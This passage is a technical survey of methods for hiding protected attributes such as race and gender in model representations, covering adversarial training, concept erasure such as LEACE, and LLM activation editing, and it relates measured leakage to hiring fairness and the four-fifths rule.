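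To see what revealed race, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. These included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". Their words were rarer in the training data than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words receive too few updates for the adversary to neutralise them. Rare words can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers combined parts of a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one, most of the leakage came from the LSTM rather than from the word embeddings.

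They also tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each kind.

| | Race (sentiment) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No method eliminated the leakage, and none was best for all three attributes. These figures also slightly understate the leakage, because they come from the setting with the lowest leakage, chosen after the results were known.

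Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on tweets in which one group wrote 80% of the examples with one label and 20% of those with the other. Without an adversary, the leakage of race in the sentiment task rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. A single adversary reduced it to 60.6%, while every larger adversary and every other workable λ left it between 62.0% and 69.4%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

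A more capable encoder can leak more. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that when BERT was trained on the same sentiment task without an adversary, an attacker could predict race 31.2 points above chance, compared with 14.5 for the LSTM. Their scrubber cut BERT's leakage to 8.2 points. This is a much larger reduction than Elazar and Goldberg achieved, but an LSTM trained with five adversaries leaked less, at 4.8 points.

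### Why the attacker needs balanced data

An attacker can score well even if the encoding reveals nothing about the group beyond its association with the task label. The résumé screener had 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, so always guessing "group A" would be right 80% of the time. Sampling 100 people from each group lowers that to 50%, but any useful encoder will reveal who is qualified, and the attacker can use that to guess the group. About 60 of the 100 people from group A are qualified, compared with 40 of the 100 from group B, so guessing "group A" for the qualified and "group B" for the rest is right about 60% of the time.

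Taking equal numbers of examples from all four combinations of group and label fixes this. The screener's data has enough for 40 of each, and the same rule then scores exactly 50%. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their attackers' data this way even when they had trained the encoder on unbalanced tweets.

If the data are left unbalanced, checking whether the attacker beats the 60% that the label alone would give can miss information that is still recoverable. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After they applied a concept-erasure method to the image embeddings, an attacker did worse at detecting tubes than the diagnosis alone would have allowed,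 but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Suppose the label and the attribute are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. An attacker who sees only the representation can do no better than guess the attribute, but one who also knows the label can work it out exactly. He et al. therefore give one of their attackers the true label and measure its success separately within each label. Their data are images, but the same reasoning applies to text.

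### A protocol for the attacker

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and save its representation of each text.
2. Balance the attacker's training and test data across every combination of group and task label.
3. Hold out texts by people who appear in neither the encoder's nor the attacker's training data.
4. Train several kinds of attacker, including linear classifiers, neural networks of different sizes and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar examples.
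5. Repeat the training with different random seeds, for the encoder as well as the attackers.
6. Pick the strongest attacker on one part of the held-out data and report its accuracy on another part.

How much information an attacker recovers can depend considerably on the kind of attacker used. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports three attacks on the race information left in tweets after erasure, where always guessing the larger group would score 50.1%. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine (which can draw curved boundaries between groups) reached 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour method reached 57.3%. Testing with the neural network alone would have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour method found. Linear attackers are an even weaker test, since Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost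 of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear attackers.

For its main results, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains a larger network three times and reports the highest leakage, which is good practice. But it trains each erasure model with five seeds and reports only the seed with the best trade-off between leakage and accuracy. A developer who can't pick the best of five models should expect somewhat worse results.

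A smaller problem with reporting the strongest attacker is that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above chance even if the attackers can recover nothing. *TEMPER* (2026), which tests face-recognition embeddings, reports a highest score of 50.5% for gender on a representation that kept almost no information about its input. Shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the highest score each time shows how high it could be by luck alone.

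Leakage is also harder to detect in small samples. With the screener's 160 balanced applicants, chance alone could easily move an attacker's accuracy by eight points in either direction, so the test could miss leakage as large as Elazar and Goldberg's 56%. With 10,000 tweets, the margin is about one point. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested directly for statistical dependence between race and its erased representations. It found none in 20 attempts with samples of 1,000 tweets from the mention task, but found some in 13 of 20 attempts with samples of 5,000. *TEMPER* notes that accuracy above chance proves some information remains, but accuracy at chance doesn't show how much is left.

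An attacker might also know how the developer edited the representations. In an experiment on toxicity rather than demographics, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* examined MiMiC, which shifts a language model's representations from toxic towards non-toxic. New classifiers still identified which representations had been toxic with 71.3% accuracy. When the attacker first reversed the shift, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations.

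An attacker who can see only a model's written output can train on that. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested this on summaries of health records, using a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs to predict recorded racial group. The 2,500 test summaries were divided equally among five groups, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The classifier did better than that for every summarisation method. Additional training to reduce leakage lowered the classifier's accuracy compared with prompting alone, but not to chance.

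### Does the leakage carry over to new text?

An attacker may learn clues that hold only in one dataset. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues tested this for gender and age in the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They trained attackers on the original Twitter data and tested them on tweets by authors held out from that data and on other sources.

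| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

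Nearly all the attackers fell to about chance accuracy outside the original dataset, even those attacking an encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had picked up accidental patterns in one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

This is a good reason to distrust a leakage figure from a single dataset. But Barrett and colleagues reused the old attackers, and a new one trained on blogs might have found clues specific to blogs. They also did not test race, where the labels largely follow dialect and the clues may be more consistent across sources. They describe their results as separate from Elazar and Goldberg's main finding that adversarial training does not always remove bias. An employer would learn most from an attacker trained and tested on its own recent résumés.

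### Measuring how hard the attribute is to recover

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that, unlike accuracy, reflects how much data an attacker needed. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice knows each person's group, and she sends Bob the groups in as few bits as possible. The measure is the length of her message, which can be shorter when the group is easier to predict from the representation.

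In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends the groups in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the groups. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(groups in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of groups, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct groups in the next one.

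Suppose there are 1,000 people in two equally large groups. Without compression, the message takes 1,000 bits. Once a classifier gives the correct group a probability of 90%, each further person adds 0.15 bits. If the classifier reaches that level after 100 people, the message takes about 237 bits. If it needs 500 people, the message takes about 576. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the attribute is much easier to recover in the first.

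Voita and Titov tested description length on part-of-speech tags and on a control task that gave each word a random tag. For one layer of a language model, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because the classifier had memorised them. Description length was correctly lower for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits). Accuracy was wrong for eight of the ten classifier designs tested, and description length for none.

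A longer description of the protected attribute indicates better debiasing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that their scrubber lengthened the description of race in tweets by 65%, compared with BERT trained without an adversary. For gender in biographies, the increase was only 0.1%, so the five-point drop in the attacker's F1 score may not mean much. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses both measures and reports some settings in which the attacker's accuracy falls to nearly random. Even a long description shows only that the attribute is hard for a given kind of classifier to recover. A different attacker, or the same one with more data, might still recover it.

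### When probes mislead

Researchers often use "probe" to mean a classifier that tests a representation. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that a probe for the protected attribute often relies on task information too, even when that information is unnecessary.

The proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for group and one for qualification. Two people from group A are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two from group B are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone separates the groups perfectly with a margin of 1, but adding the two numbers also does so with a margin of 1.41. The probe will therefore use qualification as well, because it correlates with group among the people nearest the boundary based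 on the first number alone.

This undermines removal methods that rely on a probe, because deleting whatever the probe uses also deletes some information about qualification. Kumar and colleagues showed this with a method that repeatedly projects out the probe's direction. They started from tweet classifiers trained not to use the protected attribute, so the method should have left the classifiers unchanged. Whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated, task accuracy eventually fell below 60%.

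Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an encoder that keeps the attribute can give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that removes it, while separating the task labels by a wider margin. Adversarial training may therefore produce the encoder that keeps the attribute. The proofs assume a frozen representation with separate features for the task and the attribute. In experiments without that assumption, on the same two Twitter datasets that Elazar and Goldberg used, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the attribute.

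The criticism is weaker for detection when the attacker's data are balanced, since the task label then no longer helps to predict the group. But leakage still shows only what a model could use, so Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score based on the model's predictions. It uses only the cases that go against the usual correlation, which for the screener are the qualified applicants from group B and the unqualified ones from group A:

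spuriousness = |1 − (model's accuracy on these cases) / (clean model's accuracy on them)|.

The screener is right about 30 of the 40 qualified applicants from group B and 140 of the 160 unqualified applicants from group A, which is 85% of these 200 applicants. If a clean model were right about 90% of them, the score would be 0.06, where 0 means no sign of reliance on the attribute. To estimate the clean model's accuracy, Kumar and colleagues train a model on examples from only one group, so that group membership can't help it predict the label.

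They also recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that already ignores the attribute, to check that the classifier still ignores it afterwards. Adversarial training failed this test in an experiment where the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negative words such as "no" and "never". The classifier barely relied on those words at first, but relied on them more as adversarial training continued.

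## Erasing an attribute without an adversary

A protected attribute can remain easy to recover from a model's representations even if the adversary failed to predict it during training. Concept erasure avoids adversarial training. It leaves the trained encoder unchanged and edits the representations it produces, usually with a projection that removes variation along chosen directions.

### Removing one direction at a time

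Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. It begins by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. This classifier multiplies a representation x by a list of weights w, so it responds to only one direction in the data. With w scaled to length 1, the method replaces every x with

x − (w · x) w.

The classifier's score is now zero for everyone. Another classifier may still be able to predict the attribute from other information in the representations, so the method trains a new one on the edited representations, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

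In Kumar and colleagues' example, two numbers describe each of four people, the first for group and the second for qualification. The classifier with the widest margin adds the two numbers, so w is (0.71, 0.71). For the person at (3, −1), w · x is 1.41. The projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (2, −2).

| | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified | Average squared change |
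|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| One nullspace projection | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Two nullspace projections | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 |
| Mean projection (see below) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 5 |
| LEACE (see below) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 |

After one projection, a second classifier can still separate (2, −2) from (−2, 2). Also removing the direction this classifier uses hides the group but destroys all information about qualification, even though each group had one qualified member.

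Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so the damage is usually smaller. On the *Bias in Bios* data, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's representations. The typical gap between men and women in how often they were classified correctly fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell more on tweets where dialect and sentiment were strongly linked. When African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the gap between dialects fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

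Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. After the method removed ten learned directions from a set of word embeddings, a linear classifier could identify male- and female-associated words 54.4% of the time. It could do so 80.7% of the time when the ten directions removed were based on pairs such as "he" and "she".

### A game with only projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, returned to the idea of an adversary but restricted what its opponent could do. A linear classifier with weights θ tries to predict the attribute z, and the other side may only apply a projection P that removes at most k directions:

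min (θ) max (P) of the total loss from predicting z with θ · Px.

The set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE relaxes the problem by allowing such averages. It alternates between improving the classifier and changing the matrix P to make the classifier worse, and returns P to the allowed set after each step.

R-LACE was compared with nullspace projection and gradient reversal on the biographies. A classifier that always guessed the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

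| BERT model | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy | Typical gap, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 points |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 points |
| Frozen, nullspace, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 points |
| Trained on the task | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 points |
| Trained on the task, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 points |
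| Trained with gradient reversal | 99.6% | 84.9% | 12.8 points |

R-LACE needed to remove only one direction, and occupation accuracy hardly changed. Gradient reversal completely failed to hide gender, although its adversary's accuracy had been close to chance during training. This result comes from only one setup, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' scrubber did better on similar biographies. In the model trained on the task, though, hiding gender with R-LACE barely narrowed the gender gap.

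### LEACE and the group means

A simpler approach, mean projection, removes the direction that joins the two groups' average representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed the rest of the representation space less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave a proof in *LEACE* that shows why the means matter. A linear classifier gives each person the score b + w · x, so a group's average score is the score of its average representation. If both groups have the same average representation, they have the same average score, whatever the weights. The losses normally used in training are convex, which means that the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. The classifier therefore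 can't do better than giving everyone the same score. Conversely, if no linear classifier can improve on a constant score for any convex loss, the group means must be equal.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. W whitens the data, rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the group, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. With two groups, the formula removes one direction.

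In the four-person example, both mean projection and LEACE hide the group and keep qualification. Mean projection sets the first number to zero. LEACE keeps the part of it that is predictable from the second number, so its average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit with a constant shift can equalise the group means with a smaller average squared change.

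Even when LEACE's guarantee holds, a simple cut-off can sometimes predict a person's group. Suppose three people in group A have a score of 0 and one has a score of 4, while all four people in group B have a score of 1. Both groups average 1, so ordinary training finds no way to tell them apart, but a cut-off at 0.5 would put seven of the eight people in the correct group. He and colleagues make a related point about AUROC and add that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit LEACE.

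On the biographies, LEACE reduced the typical gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the occupation classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 15.8 points. Reporting only the first result would overstate the benefit if someone later retrains the classifier.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can often still recover the attribute. R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on word embeddings to chance, but a small neural network still identified gender more than 90% of the time. After nullspace projection, a similar network was 85% accurate.

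A classifier that is almost linear can also reveal the erased attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a yes-or-no classifier's decisions can't reveal an attribute hidden from linear classifiers. The decisions can reveal it when the classifier has more than two labels.

Suppose group A's representations cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained to predict the group learns nothing. But a classifier trained to choose among four occupations, one for each cluster, can still reveal the group exactly through the occupation it chooses. Each occupation's score is linear, but choosing the highest score is not. This example shows only that such leakage can happen. However, *Bias in Bios* has 28 occupations,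 and a neural network has many later layers that could combine the remaining information about the group in similar ways.

One response is to apply LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted an edit to the first layer, passed the edited representations to the next, and repeated this through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes what later layers receive. They tested this on grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, so it is uncertain how well it would hide a protected attribute.

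Another response is to erase nonlinear information directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute and uses its gradient to move each representation towards the network's decision boundary. It then repeats the process with a new network. For a linear classifier, the gradient step is the same as nullspace projection.

More recent methods remove more information about the attribute, but not all of it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, for example, a nearest-neighbour attacker could still predict race somewhat better than chance after erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear attacker while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be as hard to detect as an encrypted message.

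### Sparing the task

Erasure can also remove too much. He and colleagues proved that avoiding this has a price when the task label and the attribute are associated, and the résumé screener shows why. Suppose a linear score averages q for qualified people and u for unqualified people, with no difference between the groups. Since 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, the groups' averages are

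0.6q + 0.4u and 0.4q + 0.6u.

These are equal only if q = u, in which case the score is useless for finding qualified people. So any method that equalises the overall means must either destroy the linear information about qualification or leave some information about group among equally qualified people. This applies to nonlinear erasure too, because a representation fully independent of group has equal group means.

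SPLINCE equalises the groups' overall means but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. He and colleagues' result implies that SPLINCE must leave the group partly readable among people with the same label. Their method, TC-LEACE, instead equalises the group means separately within each label. Choosing between SPLINCE and TC-LEACE resembles choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds.

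In tests on chest X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, while leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's. On photographs of faces, it helped mainly when the task and the attribute were strongly associated. Fitting TC-LEACE requires task and attribute labels for each example, but applying it to new data requires neither. The theorem applies equally to text, but these experiments used only images.

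### Editing a language model as it runs

Developers can apply the same idea inside an LLM while it processes a résumé. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of removing a concept from a model's internal representations is a special case of LEACE in which the data is already centred and whitened.

Karvonen and Marks tested this kind of edit on hiring decisions. They gave LLMs real IT résumés with names and pronouns that indicated a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

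The instructions worked when the prompt was simple, and the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and there were also smaller gaps in favour of women. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference.

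Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect it. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks first ran them on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average representations for two groups, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. They also found b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each representation v with

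v − (v · u − b) u.

For example, if the averages along u were 3 for Black candidates and 1 for White candidates, the edit would set every representation's value along u to 2. The researchers made this edit for race and gender, at every layer and for every word or word fragment. Setting the value to zero had worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the gap between candidates from historically Black and predominantly White colleges, even though the directions came from other scenarios, where names or explicit statements indicated race. This strengthens the case that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

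The next table gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and overall interview rates in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

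Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to reduced bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising White candidates to the level of Black candidates would close an 11-point gap but add only 5.5 points to the overall rate. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 5.5, for a total of 11. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general, and an employer would need to adjust the threshold to correct for that.

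The results are strong for such a simple edit, and they are better evidence than most because the directions came from different data. However, the résumés all came from one field, most prompts had no detailed job description, and the models are now well over a year old. Karvonen and Marks also could not edit the commercial models, because editing requires access to a model's internal representations.

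### Steering and masking

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal representations instead of removing a direction. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tested it on TabPFN, which uses the same broad design as an LLM but makes predictions from tables. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in children and predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data.

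They built counterfactual pairs in two ways. One changed only the recorded race, and the other let a small LLM also change anything else it judged race would have affected. They switched off each of the model's 12 layers in turn and chose the one that most reduced the counterfactual gap, though it accounted for only 1.6% of the gap. They used the difference between that layer's representations of the two versions as the steering vector. The table shows the results in percentage points at the same steering strength.

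| Source of the vector | Tested on | Change in counterfactual gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race changed only | Infections | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infections, race changed only | COMPAS | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, race changed only | COMPAS | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| COMPAS, race changed only | Infections | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Infections, LLM-made pairs | Infections | −2.1 | 0 |
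| Infections, LLM-made pairs | COMPAS | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, LLM-made pairs | COMPAS | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| COMPAS, LLM-made pairs | Infections | −8.8 | 0 |

The gap fell in seven of the eight settings, and vectors from one task often worked on the other. But adding the same vector to both versions of a record doesn't change the difference between them at that layer, so the gap can narrow only through the way later layers respond. This may be why it widened in one case. Karvonen and Marks's edit is more direct because it gives both versions the same value along the chosen direction. The results also come from only two tables of data, so they are weak evidence about text.

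Another approach is to switch off attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words an LLM draws on at each step. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffHeads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. The method finds heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones. They asked LLMs questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and a second LLM usually counted an answer as unfair if it picked a side. For direct answers, switching off these heads cut the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

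They describe the effect on general ability as minimal, but Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 86.3% to 82.1%. Declining to answer a loaded question is also very different from treating two job applicants equally.

### Choosing between erasure and adversarial training

Erasure is usually better to try first when the encoder is already fixed. LEACE needs only a sample of representations with group labels, so an employer can use it on embeddings bought from a provider. Editing inside an LLM requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial chatbot's customers don't have.

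Erasure also takes less computation than adversarial training. LEACE calculates its edit directly from averages and covariances, and was about 100 times faster than R-LACE in Belrose and colleagues' tests. Adversarial training may need many runs to find a workable λ and check that the result is stable. Editing every layer of an LLM takes more computation than editing one representation, but it doesn't require retraining the model.

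A developer can switch off an erasure edit to restore the original model, which makes the edit easier to test and to withdraw if it causes harm. Adversarial training changes the encoder, so restoring the original requires a saved copy. Someone who receives only the edited representations can't undo a projection by calculation, because it has discarded part of the data. They can undo steering by subtracting the steering vector if they know it.

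LEACE's guarantee is exact but applies only to linear classifiers trained with a convex loss on the data used to fit LEACE. It therefore suits a system in which a single linear layer makes a yes-or-no decision. Adversarial training has no comparable guarantee in practice, but its adversary can be nonlinear and the encoder can adapt to it. Adversarial training is worth trying when the developer is training the encoder anyway and the encoder's output will go to a neural network. With either method, the developer should test the final representations by training new nonlinear classifiers to predict the attribute from them.

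## Whether hiding the attribute equalises the decisions

Adversarial training and concept erasure change how much information a model's representations contain about a person's group, but an employer is accountable for who gets an interview. Selection rates will be equal across groups if the representations contain no such information, but they can differ a lot if even a little remains. In experiments, the amount remaining has been a poor predictor of how equally a model treats the groups.

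### What perfect removal guarantees

If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both groups, even the best possible adversary learns nothing about the group from them. Madras and colleagues' result implies that every screener built on these representations selects both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

Hiding the attribute does not guarantee equal opportunity. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does when the data contain equal numbers of every combination of group and label, as theirs did, but their argument needs a further assumption. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the representation records only whether someone is either a qualified member of group A or an unqualified member of group B. Half of each group fits that description, so the representation reveals nothing about the group. But a screener that selects everyone who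 fits it would take all of group A's qualified applicants and none of group B's.

Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced iterative nullspace projection, point out that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among the nurses in it. In their experiments on biographies, they therefore trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, so the projections would hide gender within occupations too.

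### How much a small leak allows

Some leakage usually remains. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connected leakage to the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

Suppose a screener selects a share a of group A and a smaller share b of group B. An attacker guesses "group A" for everyone selected and "group B" for everyone rejected. These guesses are wrong for a share b of group B and a share 1 − a of group A. The average of the two error rates, known as the balanced error, is

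(b + 1 − a)/2 = 1/2 − (a − b)/2.

If the screener fails the four-fifths rule, a is more than 1.25b, so a − b is more than b/4. The balanced error is therefore less than

1/2 − b/8.

An attacker who has the representation can do at least this well, because the decisions come from the representation.

The résumé screener selects 35% of group B, so b = 0.35 and the balanced error is below 45.6%. This is equivalent to an accuracy above 54.4% on a sample with equal numbers from each group. If even the best possible attacker scored less than 54.4%, any screener built on the representation that selected at least 35% of group B would pass the four-fifths rule.

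Elazar and Goldberg's attacker identified race 56% of the time after adversarial training, which is too high to guarantee an impact ratio of at least 0.8. At that accuracy, the selection rates could be 47% and 35%, a ratio of 0.74. If the best attacker's accuracy is q and the lower selection rate is b, the impact ratio could be as low as b/(b + 2q − 1). This follows from an exact formula in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), which also extends the result to thresholds other than 0.8.

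| Selection rate in group B | Attacker accuracy needed for the guarantee | Lowest possible impact ratio at 56% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | below 50.3% | 0.14 |
| 10% | below 51.3% | 0.45 |
| 35% | below 54.4% | 0.74 |
| 60% | below 57.5% | 0.83 |

The guarantee is much harder to obtain for selective jobs. If an employer interviews 14% of group A and 2% of group B, members of group A are seven times as likely to get an interview. Yet an attacker who guessed the group from those decisions would be right only 56% of the time.

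Feldman and colleagues also proved a converse. If an attacker can predict the group well enough, selecting everyone the attacker assigns to group A fails the four-fifths rule. But an employer's screener may select people differently, so the attacker's success doesn't show that the screener's decisions are unequal.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the decisions are equal either. Feldman and colleagues propose certifying a dataset by training classifiers to predict the group. In their tests, the datasets that passed showed no disparate impact with any of three classifiers. But the guarantee depends on how well the best possible attacker can predict the group, and no one can be sure of having found that attacker. A real attacker's failure is only evidence that the decisions are equal, and the evidence is stronger when the attacker is more capable.

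The attacker's accuracy also depends on the sample. Measuring leakage beyond the task label requires equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people from each group. The four-fifths rule concerns everyone who applies, so a test for it should use equal numbers from each group but keep each group's natural share of qualified people. On that sample, an attacker can guess the group correctly from the screener's decisions 57.5% of the time. On the fully balanced sample, accuracy is only 51.0%, so the test would miss that the screener's impact ratio of 0.7 fails the rule.

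### What equal selection rates cost

Completely removing the attribute limits accuracy when the groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

In the résumé example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. If the employer selects the same share s of each group, it must misjudge at least |0.6 − s| of group A and |s − 0.4| of group B, because selecting more or fewer people than are qualified means misjudging some of them. These two figures add up to at least 0.2 for any s. The table shows the fewest possible mistakes.

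| Share selected from each group | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | Total, of 500 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 (20%) | 0 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 50 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 (20%) | 20 |

Selecting 60% gives the fewest mistakes because group B is smaller, but all of those mistakes are in group B. The bound counts all mistakes equally, although their effects differ. At 60%, the employer interviews 20 unqualified people from group B, while at 40% it rejects 80 qualified people from group A.

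The bound limits how accurate a screener can be, so it may not affect a mediocre one. The screener in the example misjudges 20% of group A and 15% of group B. These error rates add up to 35%, which is above the 20% minimum, so the screener could in principle equalise its selection rates without making more mistakes. Allowing the selection rates to differ by 5 points would lower the minimum to 15%.

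*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses an alternative aim, equal error rates, which a perfect screener would satisfy. But all of these calculations assume that the "qualified" labels are correct. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be desirable if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions.

### Gender gaps in 28 occupations

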